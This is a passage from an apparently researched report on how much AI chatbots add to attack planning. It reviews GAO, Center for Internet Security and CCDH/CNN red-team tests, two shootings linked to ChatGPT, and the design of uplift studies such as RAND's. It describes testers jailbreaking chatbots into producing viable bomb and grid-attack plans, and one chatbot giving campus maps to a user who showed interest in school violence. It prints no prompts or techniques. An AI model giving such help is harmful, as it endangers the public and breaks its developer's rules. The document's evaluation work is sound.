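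Bellingcat repeated the exercise two months later, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reprinted the results in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. The researchers dropped five photographs they had since published, because a model might have found them online. They scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or a trail).

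Google's AI Mode, a search product built on a version of Gemini 2.5, came first. OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 did much worse than the older o4-mini-high. For one picture of a city street, o4-mini-high named the right street, while GPT-5, in its slower reasoning mode, chose the wrong country. Only AI Mode correctly located a photograph of a Dutch beach hotel with a Ferris wheel behind it. Most of the older models had recognised the Netherlands but picked another seaside town with a Ferris wheel, and two versions of GPT-5 put the hotel in France.

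Most of the models invented an answer at least once, and even the best were sometimes confidently wrong. Twenty photographs are too few to rank the models precisely, and the winner was a search tool, so its lead may come partly from retrieval as well as inference. The test is also more than a year old. Today's models are probably better, but GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, so a newer model doesn't necessarily improve at every task.

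*From Pixels to Places* (2025) compared ten models and found them more accurate at locating photos from North America and Western Europe than from less documented regions, and better in cities and near landmarks. The pattern for stored facts is similar, since places that are photographed often are also described often. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* scores models on both the country they name and their distance in kilometres from the true location. The difference matters here because an answer can do well in a guessing game and still not help anyone find a particular building.

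One wrong inference can also lead to others. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports an experiment in which models identified the place of a news photograph more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. A model that got the place wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too, because later steps built on the first error.

### How general skill can raise the risk

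Even if a developer could guarantee that its model had memorised nothing sensitive about any building, the model could still find the library's newsletter, read it and connect it with two other pages. The steps are the same for any building. A developer who improves an agent's score on BrowseComp improves this ability for every subject the agent will answer questions about, and filtering the training data would do little to limit it.

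An agent that correctly answers nine in ten questions designed to be hard supplies much of the effort and know-how that the Department of Justice and EPA counted on in 2000. Calderon's results show that reasoning before answering can also help a model recall facts already in its weights, so a developer can make more of those facts available without adding new data.

Better searching can't find unpublished facts, so the added risk is greatest for facts that are public but scattered. Even for those, the benchmarks show that agents succeed, but not that they do better than a determined person with a search engine. Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat on locating photographs. Higgins called the new models "just the same job done quicker" and added that someone still has to check the result.

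### Errors the user cannot see

The wheelchair user can easily check by telephoning the library, but someone planning a crime may not want to attract attention by asking staff or visiting the site.

Small error rates also add up when a plan depends on several details. If each detail has a 90 percent chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all of them are right is 59 percent for five details and 35 percent for ten. In practice the errors may be related, as they were for the news photographs. One wrong assumption, such as confusing two buildings with similar names, could then make every detail wrong.

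If a model said "I don't know" whenever it lacked an answer, its user would get fewer details but could rely on them. For someone who cannot check the details, that may be more useful than a longer answer that includes plausible guesses. Developers are working to reduce invented answers because ordinary users need reliable ones, but this also makes the models more dependable for the few who would misuse them.

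A model's errors are an unreliable safeguard because some plans don't depend on exact details. GAO judged the plans in its tests feasible. Someone who already knows the place, such as a former employee, can also spot most mistakes quickly.

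## What have tests of chatbots and real attacks shown?

News coverage of chatbots and violence tends to merge four questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help plan a surprise party in a colleague's office building. Willingness is whether the chatbot agrees to help. Detail is whether it gives general advice or names a room and a time. Feasibility is whether the plan would work if somebody tried it. Added capability is whether the chatbot helps the organiser do better than they could have with a search engine and a few phone calls.

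Three groups published tests of chatbots and attack planning in 2026, and investigators have connected ChatGPT accounts to two mass shootings. This evidence is fairly good on whether chatbots will help and how much detail they give, weaker on whether the plans would work, and very weak on whether chatbots make attackers more capable.

### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI tools for malicious purposes. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios. In one, a chatbot helps someone build an explosive device to cause mass casualties. In the other, it helps someone attack the electrical grid to cause economic harm. GAO used April 2026 statistics to pick the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two of them to each scenario.

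*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users and that the companies did not know about the tests. The investigators tested each platform once. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), they ended a test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it had not. All four tests produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Every plan included a method and a specific location, and three also suggested when to act.

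Each platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but GAO got past these safeguards with what it calls common techniques. It has not published the techniques or the prompts, or disclosed which platform produced which plan.

GAO then checked whether the plans would work. Experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). One of these experts was a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). The investigators also visited suggested locations and found mistakes. In one case the roads were in the wrong place, and in another high walls would have blocked the view (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after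 watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026).

These mistakes concern layout, a local detail that models often get wrong, and the investigators noticed them by going to look. GAO still judged the plans viable. According to Brinsa, GAO considers a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out using the platform's answers. That is a lower standard than success, which would also depend on traffic, weather and the police. GAO also could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

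The verdict covers each plan as a whole, so it reflects both technical and operational security knowledge. An expert who confirms that a device would detonate is judging the chemistry and engineering, while an investigator who finds a wall in the way is judging the layout. A plan could be labeled "viable" mainly because its technical part was sound, or because its operational errors were easy to correct on arrival. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that operational knowledge alone made the plans dangerous.

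### Four tests, four plans

GAO's four successes in four tests are too small a sample to give a precise success rate. If each platform gave a determined tester a viable plan only half the time, GAO would still have had a one in sixteen chance of succeeding in all four tests. The result makes a very low success rate unlikely, but it can't distinguish a platform that would give a determined tester such a plan nearly every time from one that would do so a little more than half the time.

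No one can use the results to rank the companies, even if GAO published the names, because each platform faced only one scenario. A difference between two plans could come from the platform, the scenario or luck. GAO assigned the scenarios at random, so it couldn't give a platform the one it was most likely to fail. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the comparison between models in its reply to GAO.

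It is also hard to decide what counts as a failure. According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, less than 1 percent, fell short of its current policy. FedScoop gives a similar account of GAO's talks with a company it does not name. Of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received benign answers and another third refusals, and in many other cases the model had steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", since the investigators still got what they were after.

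Both counts can be right. Someone who wants a plan needs only one set of useful answers, and a hundred refusals along the way would just delay them. The useful material may also have been spread over many answers. If so, a reviewer who graded each answer separately could pass nearly all of them, even though the whole conversation amounted to a plan. Officials faced the same aggregation problem with the chemical-plant data, but here it would arise within a single chat. OpenAI's count doesn't show whether the material was spread out this way, because three bad answers might have contained everything that mattered.

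The distinction affects how developers should test their products. A model with a very high refusal rate could still fail by GAO's measure, which is whether a persistent person eventually gets enough information.

### The companies' replies

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it continued to work on safety with each release, and OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond. Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester who lies about the purpose of a request can extract harmful material, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail.

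A covert test through a chat window reveals only some of the layers. A company may suspend an account or report a user to the police after a conversation has ended. In one of GAO's tests, a company locked the account, but only after the platform had given the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). A late suspension can't take back a plan, but it could still matter if the user has weeks of preparation ahead and the company also tells the police.

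SpaceXAI objected that GAO had used a paid US account, which it said has a lower risk profile and different moderation rules. This limits how far the Grok result applies to anonymous or free users. But attackers can also pay for a subscription, so the objection is less reassuring about them, although a payment may leave a record that helps the police.

The claim that the models have since improved is plausible but hard to assess. The companies have replaced or updated most of the products GAO tested, but GAO has not reported repeating its tests on the newer ones. The newer models are also more capable, so if one produces a plan despite its safeguards, the plan might contain fewer mistakes about roads and walls.

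### The missing comparison

The most important objection, which Raw Story attributes to the companies, is that GAO had no control group. Nobody tried to produce the same plans with a search engine instead of a chatbot, so the tests cannot show whether the chatbots made a difference.

GAO accepts that the information "wasn't new" but says the danger lies in speed, because the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". GAO's investigators obtained plans in under 12 hours, which puts an upper limit on the time that people like them need with a chatbot. The "weeks or months" figure is an estimate, because the tests did not measure how long the work would take without a chatbot.

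GAO's results don't show how much time the chatbots saved the investigators. With a search engine, the same work might have taken them 15 hours, in which case the chatbots saved very little time, or six weeks, in which case they saved a great deal.

The rule for stopping counted working hours, while people usually count calendar weeks and months. Someone who spends an hour each evening on a 12-hour task takes nearly two weeks to finish it. A fair comparison would count hours of effort on both sides.

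GAO's investigators are also unusual users, because even when they pose as beginners they still know how to run an investigation and recognise a useful answer. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. An amateur might need much longer with a chatbot, but might also need much longer without one, or never finish. The chatbot could therefore help an amateur more than it helped the investigators, even if the amateur's plan was worse, but the tests cannot show whether it does.

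Finally, research is only part of an attack. If someone needs four months to obtain materials and prepare, cutting the research from three weeks to a day shortens the whole project by less than a fifth. But the saving may matter more to a lone attacker who would otherwise lose interest after a few frustrating evenings.

Some saving is very likely, because agents are good at gathering scattered facts. Its size is still unknown, and measuring it requires a controlled uplift study, in which comparable people attempt the same task with and without a model.

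The objection doesn't affect GAO's finding about safeguards. The companies' own rules prohibit this kind of help, and all four platforms gave it. That finding needs no control group, because the platforms broke the rules even if the same help was available elsewhere. FedScoop quotes Walsh as saying that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, and the tests support that statement. They give less support to Hassan's claim that a terrorist can log on and leave in under 12 hours with a concrete playbook for a deadly attack. GAO's investigators did something close to this, but their results don't show whether a typical terrorist could.

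### The Center for Internet Security's tests

The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit that advises state and local governments, had done similar work a few months earlier. Its report *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (March 2026) describes tests of three popular platforms between August and December 2025. The analysts used a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and asked about explosive devices, attacks on critical infrastructure, the targeting of law enforcement and weaknesses at the US border. All three platforms gave detailed information on every topic.

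The analysts judged that the information was "likely accessible via traditional open-source research methods". This agrees with GAO's statement that its information was not new, and the agreement is some evidence for both because the two organisations worked separately and used different scenarios. But "likely" is the analysts' professional opinion, and they do not report giving the same questions to a second group with a search engine. Their judgement therefore has the same weakness as GAO's "weeks or months" claim, although it supports the opposite conclusion.

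The Center still concluded that public access to highly specific information had changed. The two statements are compatible if access includes how easily someone can get a fact, as it did in the chemical-plant dispute, as well as whether the fact is public. The Center's tests do not show how much easier the chatbots made it to get this information.

The analysts also forecast, with moderate confidence, that people planning harm were highly likely to increase their use of these tools, and that developers were unlikely to improve safety significantly while keeping the products fully useful to legitimate users. The second forecast is more contentious because it implies that a safer chatbot must be noticeably worse. A test of ten chatbots, published in the same month, offers some evidence against it.

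### Ten chatbots and simulated teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for tighter regulation of online platforms, carried out that test with CNN. Their researchers posed as teenagers planning violence. According to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), they ran hundreds of tests on the default free versions of the products between November 5 and December 11, 2025. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Snapchat's My AI.

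The researchers used 18 scenarios, with questions about targets and weapons. Across all the products, the chatbots gave actionable assistance about 75 percent of the time, but the rate varied widely by product. Perplexity helped in every case and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude refused in 33 of 36 conversations. My AI was the only other product that consistently refused.

CCDH and CNN also recorded whether a chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence, and nine of the ten did not do so reliably. Claude actively discouraged it in 76 percent of interactions. A chatbot can refuse a question without discouraging violence, and refusal alone may have little effect if the information is public, because the person can look elsewhere.

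In one conversation, ChatGPT supplied maps of a high-school campus to a user who had expressed interest in school violence. Campus maps are layout information, and many schools publish them for parents and visitors. The answer probably added very little information, but giving it to that user was a serious failure. It can therefore count heavily in a measure of a chatbot's willingness to help and hardly at all in a measure of the capability the chatbot adds.

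An answer is "actionable" if a person could act on it, even if the plan is not feasible. A confident answer that named the wrong entrance could count. The rates from CCDH and CNN measure how often the chatbots gave such help, whereas GAO's investigators consulted experts and visited locations before they called a plan viable.

The differences between products are the most informative result. All the large chatbots draw on broadly similar public text, and several can search the web, so it is unlikely that Perplexity had far more information about targets than Claude did. Their different responses more plausibly reflect what each developer trained or instructed its product to do when a user appears dangerous. CCDH argued that Claude's refusals prove that "effective safety mechanisms clearly exist".

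That is true for a user who makes little effort to hide violent intentions, and it is evidence against the Center for Internet Security's pessimistic forecast. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also measured how often each chatbot refused harmless people, because the cautious chatbots may have refused them too. A chatbot that refused every question about a building's entrances would do very well in a test with only simulated attackers, but it would be useless to a wheelchair user trying to find a step-free one.

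GAO's tests also limit CCDH's argument. Claude was among the four platforms that later produced a viable plan, after investigators worked to get past its safeguards. A safeguard that stops a careless teenager can still fail against a persistent adult. It would still be useful, because many attackers are careless.

The companies replied much as they did to GAO. Meta told CNN that it had made an unspecified fix, and Microsoft said that new safety features had improved Copilot's responses. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, said that its site has prominent disclaimers and the conversations are fictional. The news report *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* cautions that the test is not a comprehensive measure of how chatbots behave. The test is also a year old, and the free products have changed since.

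The three tests answered different questions, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their headlines:

| | GAO | Center for Internet Security | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Spring 2026 | August to December 2025 | November to December 2025 |
| Products | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Testers | Investigators who got past safeguards | Analysts who got past safeguards | Simulated teenagers |
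| Willingness | All 4, after resistance | All 3, after a jailbreak | About 75% of the time |
| Detail | Method and place, usually timing | Detailed on every topic | "Actionable" help |
| Feasibility | Experts and site visits | Not reported | Not measured |
| Added capability | Estimated, not measured | Judged by analysts, not measured | Not measured |

The bottom row matters most for deciding whether operational security knowledge is a separate risk, but none of the three groups measured it. Real attacks might seem a better source of evidence because the people involved were not pretending.

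### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested a student at the university. The evidence included records of his conversations with ChatGPT.

An April 2026 Politico article, reproduced on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, reports that the suspect allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT and that Florida's attorney general had expanded an investigation into OpenAI. The attorney general alleges that ChatGPT answered questions about weapons and ammunition, and about when and where the campus would be busiest. When and where a campus is busiest is operational information, though it concerns crowds more than guards or locks.

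OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could have found in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. The company also says that after the shooting it identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to the police.

The two sides largely agree that the conversations took place but disagree about what the answers meant in context. A student who asks when the student union is busiest may want a quiet table for lunch, and the answer is harmless on its own. The attorney general's case depends on reading the questions together, as evidence of a purpose that should have been apparent. OpenAI's reply treats the answers as separate facts, each of them public. The disagreement over GAO's 325 responses is the same.

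The case is also weak evidence that ChatGPT added to the suspect's capability, because he was a student on that campus and could have learned when a building was crowded by walking past it. RAND's researchers thought that serious attackers would get current details this way. ChatGPT might have told him more that he didn't know about weapons, but that would be a different kind of knowledge.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

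On February 10, 2026, a former student of the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at the school. The attacker died at the scene.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, after its monitoring systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the police only after the attack. It later disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and the company has since changed its rules on when to refer users to them.

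ABC News mentions the Florida and Canadian shootings together as cases in which authorities say gunmen used AI to plan, but the public evidence about them is quite different. The dispute in Florida is over particular questions and answers, while the dispute about the Canadian shooting, at Tumbler Ridge, is mostly over what OpenAI knew and whether it should have warned someone. Much less is public about any practical help ChatGPT gave in the Tumbler Ridge case, and a flagged conversation about violence did not necessarily contain a floor plan or a schedule.

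Families of victims have sued OpenAI. The courts have not yet decided whether the company had a duty to warn the police, whether it should have designed ChatGPT to recognise the danger, or whether the chatbot contributed to the deaths. The complaints' descriptions of the chatbot's role are still allegations.

The duty to warn doesn't depend on uplift. If a customer tells a barber about a plan to hurt someone, the barber may be the only person able to prevent it, even without having helped with the plan. Similarly, a court could hold OpenAI responsible for staying silent even if ChatGPT's answers had taught the attacker nothing. Such a verdict would be important for the company's policies on reporting users, but it would not be evidence that chatbots supply dangerous operational knowledge.

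### Why use does not establish a difference

A chatbot made the difference if, without it, the attack would not have happened or would have done less harm. A record of the conversation can't establish that, because it shows what the person asked and what the chatbot replied, but not what they would have done with a search engine, a friend or an afternoon at the site of the attack. People also carried out mass shootings long before chatbots existed, so not having one doesn't prevent them.

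Police find maps, messages and search histories on suspects' phones because nearly everybody's phone contains them. As chatbots become equally common, police will find conversations with them in more cases, even if chatbots have no effect on violence.

Using a chatbot doesn't guarantee success, either. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Building missiles is a problem of technical knowledge, and a cruder aim might have been easier to achieve. But if investigators counted only attempts that ended in an attack, they would overestimate how much chatbots help.

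The cases that reach the news are not a representative sample. They leave out people who gave up on an attack after a chatbot refused to help or talked them out of it, since no crime followed and nobody examined their phones. They also leave out attackers who deleted their conversations, or whose conversations the police never obtained. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether chatbots prevent more violence than they assist.

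A chatbot may also contribute to an attack by strengthening a user's resolve, even if all the information it gives is already public. Unlike a page of search results, it can express sympathy with a grievance and reply at any hour. *NC members of Congress call on Google, OpenAI to address chatbot involvement* (Kingdollar, 2026) describes a June 2026 letter from dozens of Democratic members of Congress to safety officials at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The letter concerned conversations that, the members said, had encouraged users who asked about crimes and suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT gave any such encouragement in the Florida case. If it did, the harm would have come from the chatbot's influence on its user, and better control of operational security knowledge would not have prevented it.

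A full record could reduce the uncertainty in an individual case. Investigators could check whether the person had already found the same facts elsewhere, whether the plan changed after a particular answer, and whether the person relied on a detail that was hard to get any other way. A plan that changed immediately after an answer would be good evidence that the chatbot influenced it, but would not show whether the original plan would have been less deadly.

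## How can the added risk be measured?

Nobody can rerun a real attack without the chatbot. But researchers can give the same task to two groups of people and let only one group use a model. If they assign people at random and score everyone's work in the same way, the uplift is the difference between the two average scores:

**Uplift = mean score with the model − mean score at the baseline**

Suppose researchers randomly assign forty teachers to plan a school trip with either a chatbot or only a search engine, and judges mark each plan out of ten without knowing which the teacher had. If the teachers with a chatbot average 6.5 and the others average 6.0, the uplift is half a point. A negative figure would mean that the chatbot made the plans worse. Without random assignment, the most capable teachers might choose the chatbot, and their skill would be mistaken for uplift.

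The result depends on what the researchers score. If judges mark only quality and everyone has a full week, a chatbot that halves the work may appear to add nothing. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) counts finding information much faster as uplift in itself. GAO described this kind of uplift but had no control group to measure it.

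The baseline also has to mean the same thing in every study. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that researchers often struggle to establish a shared baseline. "Internet search" has also become vaguer, because a search engine that puts an AI-written answer above its links is no longer a baseline without a language model.

### Refusal rates and quizzes

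A refusal rate takes much less work to measure. A tester sends the model a list of dangerous requests and counts how many it declines. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for agents, separates refusals by the model from requests blocked by the provider's safety filter. The same model could therefore have different refusal rates in two products with different filters. The benchmark also pairs risky tasks with routine ones, because a harmless request that mentions a toxin can also trigger a refusal.

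A refusal rate does not show how much a model adds to what people can already learn from other sources. Refusing to give a museum's opening hours counts as a refusal, even though the hours are posted on the door. The rate also does not measure whether answers are useful, so a model can lower it by answering dangerous requests with nonsense that helps no one.

A high score on a knowledge quiz doesn't show how much a model adds to what people can already do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites findings that GPT-4 correctly answered 60 to 75 percent of the questions on WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It also cites experiments with a range of models, in which people with access to a model did not do significantly better than groups with only the internet. The quiz tests the model alone, and a person with a search engine might have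 found many of the same answers. It also provides a list of options, which someone making a plan would have to think of themselves.

The total score can also be misleading. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that gets three quarters of a quiz's questions wrong, but whose correct answers together give fairly complete instructions for one task. That model could be more dangerous than one with a higher score whose correct answers are scattered across many subjects.

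Quizzes are still useful for comparing generations of models if the questions are hard enough. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Models' recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

### RAND's red-team experiment

The main published example of an uplift study with a baseline group is a RAND experiment on planning biological attacks, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024). They used models from the summer of 2023, so their findings are very weak evidence about today's models. But they described the design in detail and published every plan's score, so readers can see what an experiment of this size can and cannot detect.

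RAND had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers. It wrote four scenarios with different aims, places and resources, and assigned three teams to each. One of the three had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

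Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging biological feasibility and four operational feasibility. Each expert first scored the plans alone. They then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored the plans again.

RAND combined the two scores into a measure of viability by multiplying them and taking the square root. This geometric mean penalises a lopsided plan. A plan with 3 for biology and 3 for operations gets a viability of 3.0, while one with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases. RAND reasoned that an attack needs both parts to work.

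| Average score | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B | Uplift, both models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | −0.75 (p = 0.37) |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | +0.31 (p = 0.41) |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | −0.22 (p = 0.64) |

On average, the teams with a model wrote slightly less viable plans. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and none of these differences came close to that threshold. No plan scored in the range RAND labelled satisfactory.

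The chat logs and interviews suggest some reasons. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its teams went back to ordinary searching. LLM B answered more readily, but its teams spent time getting past its safeguards and checking its answers. RAND tested the models only with their safeguards in place. One team said that LLM A "just saves time". Every team had the same seven weeks, so saved time could affect the scores only if the team used it to improve its plan.

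The operational scores matter most here. The teams with LLM A scored at least as high as the internet-only team in all four scenarios, and 0.88 points higher on average (p = 0.14). RAND thought this could be random variation, because it had made four comparisons (two models on two kinds of feasibility) and a model came out ahead in only one. It was unclear from the logs whether the lead came from LLM A's answers.

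Another possible explanation is that a team's operational score can rise because it neglected the science, in which case the plan as a whole may be no better. One of the LLM A teams had the lowest biological score of all, 1.25, and had concentrated on operations instead. Another avoided some of the harder biology, which left it more time for operational design. The same explanation applies to any attempt to score operational planning separately.

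### What twelve teams could detect

A high p-value can mean that the models made no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The second possibility is hard to dismiss in RAND's study, because the viability scores of the eight plans written with a model ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. That spread is about fourteen times the average difference RAND was trying to interpret.

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. To calculate it, take the variance of the scores in each group (a measure of their spread), divide it by the number of teams, add the two results, and take the square root. For RAND's viability scores, this gives

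√(0.34 / 4 + 0.99 / 8) ≈ 0.46

With so few teams, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The data are therefore compatible with any effect from models making plans about 1.2 points worse to making them about 0.8 points better.

If the models had truly improved plans by half a point, an experiment of this size, with as much variation between teams, would have produced a significant result only about one time in seven. For an improvement of a full point, the chance would have been about one in two. A full point is roughly the improvement from a plan with "significant flaws" to one with "multiple flaws" on RAND's scale.

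For LLM A's operational scores, the same calculation gives an interval from about −0.5 to +2.3, which is consistent with a small negative effect, no effect or a very large benefit. The interval is this wide because the calculation compares only four teams with four others. RAND scored operational planning separately, but it had too few teams to tell whether the models helped with it.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They estimated that their sample could reveal a difference of about 1.0, and that they would need one ten times as large to detect a difference of 0.22. The usual rule is that halving the effect quadruples the sample required, which puts the figure closer to twenty times. Twelve teams could use up to 2,880 hours of work and 120 teams up to 28,800, not counting the time experts would need to read the plans.

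Three additional teams show how much the scores depended on who was on the team. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans, written using a model, scored 2.12 and 1.25. RAND had no similar team working with the internet alone, so it could not tell whether the models had helped these two teams. The third team knew language models very well and scored 5.24, the highest of all. RAND credited the team's careful reading of academic papers more than the model. Only four experts scored that plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

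### What the critics said

RAND has stated its conclusion more strongly than its data support. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's statement that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and calls this a possible overstatement because the experiment covered only planning. In its summary of the report, RAND wrote more carefully that the models "did not measurably change the risk". The word "measurably" is an important qualification because the interval is so wide.

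Walsh also objects that a single score doesn't show why a plan failed. Two plans with the same score may have different flaws, and a safeguard against one flaw might not address the other. RAND made a similar point about its own scoring and suggested dividing biology and operations into smaller parts. For operational security knowledge, that could mean giving separate scores to a plan's timing and its use of a building's layout.

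RAND did not name the two models, to avoid implying that one product was especially risky. Walsh notes that other researchers therefore cannot check whether the same model would give the same result again, or whether models with particular features help more. Walsh makes some of the same criticisms of OpenAI's 2024 study, which scored acquisition separately.

Problems with funding and access are harder to fix. A company that pays for tests of its own model has an interest in the result, but outside researchers may not be able to test an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

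### Later studies

By 2025, developers were reporting larger effects. According to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic found in a May 2025 trial on acquiring bioweapons that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53, enough for the company to activate stricter safeguards. A month earlier, OpenAI concluded that its models were approaching its own "high" level of biological risk.

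Those results make RAND's finding about 2023 models a poor guide to later ones. But a multiple doesn't show how many points scores rose. Going from 10 to 25 and going from 30 to 76 both multiply the score by about 2.5, but the uplift is 15 points in the first case and 46 in the second. The post also gives one figure for all the tasks, which doesn't separate scientific help from logistical help.

The 2026 study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights tested the kind of untrained user for whom RAND had no baseline. It also went further in scoring operational planning, because a separate operational panel estimated the chance of being stopped in each phase. These probabilities are easier to interpret than a 4 on a nine-point scale, and they let researchers see which phase a model affects most. They are still expert estimates, though, and nobody can check them against real outcomes.

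Both RAND and the Amazon team scored operational planning as part of a plan for an unconventional weapon. Participants in such studies divide limited time between science and logistics, as RAND's teams did, and their choice of weapon affects their choice of location. The studies' operational scores may therefore not accurately reflect how much a model would help with operational planning alone.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a method for turning test results into risk estimates. In its main example, a model increases the number of science graduates who could make a dangerous pathogen and enables them to design worrying operational plans. Because the example includes both conditions, a large uplift in laboratory skill alone would not justify the same estimate.

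Zhang argues that researchers should also state in advance which kind of attacker a test represents, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Prior knowledge probably matters even more for buildings than for biology. A model might help a stranger a great deal and a former employee not at all, so an average over the two would be inaccurate for both.

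Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. For example, the upper end of RAND's confidence interval would have to be close to zero before anyone could say that the models gave no meaningful help.

### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

Controlled experiments are slow, and developers release models often. Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group therefore built the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework to estimate the added risk more quickly. So far it covers only bacterial weapons, but it includes operational steps as well as technical ones.

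The framework divides an attack into categories, the categories into elements, the elements into tasks, and the tasks into queries, which are the questions someone might ask to complete a task. If the subject were a wedding, "venue" might be a category, "getting guests inside" an element, "arranging step-free access" a task, and "how wide is the side door?" a query. A prompt is the exact text a tester gives the model.

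Ten biosecurity experts helped define nine categories and 27 elements, and listed 117 tasks. The categories include target selection, acquisition, production, delivery, and OPSEC, which here means the attacker's efforts to avoid discovery. The experts labelled each task as technical, operational or mixed, and as essential or merely helpful. Seven experts and eight non-specialists then wrote 2,991 queries. The non-specialists took part because beginners ask different questions. Ackerman and colleagues argue that less skilled attackers are more likely both to attempt an attack and to benefit from a model's help.

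The researchers removed duplicates, unclear queries, and queries that people could easily answer without an AI tool. They also set aside many general security queries for possible use in another benchmark, because those would apply to any kind of terrorism. Leaving them out made sense for a test of biological risk, but it removed much of what this report calls operational security knowledge. Of the 1,361 remaining queries, 91 concerned target selection and 95 concerned OPSEC, together about one in seven.

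*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned this structure into a test. They gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts by writing new ones, asking specialists to probe models, and searching existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, checked how useful each prompt was for detecting uplift, and applied quality controls, which left 1,010 prompts.

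To pass the uplift check, a prompt had to be one that traditional search tools could not easily answer. There were four possible reasons:

- The information might not be on the web.
- The question was too complex for simple searches and needed further analysis.
- The information was probably available, but finding all of it could take several hours.
- A traditional search gave an inaccurate answer.

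The second and third reasons cover aggregation, so the framework is one of the few tests designed to detect the help a model might give with scattered facts. But it compares a model with a search engine on one question at a time, rather than comparing two groups of people, so it cannot give a mean difference like RAND's.

### The pilot results

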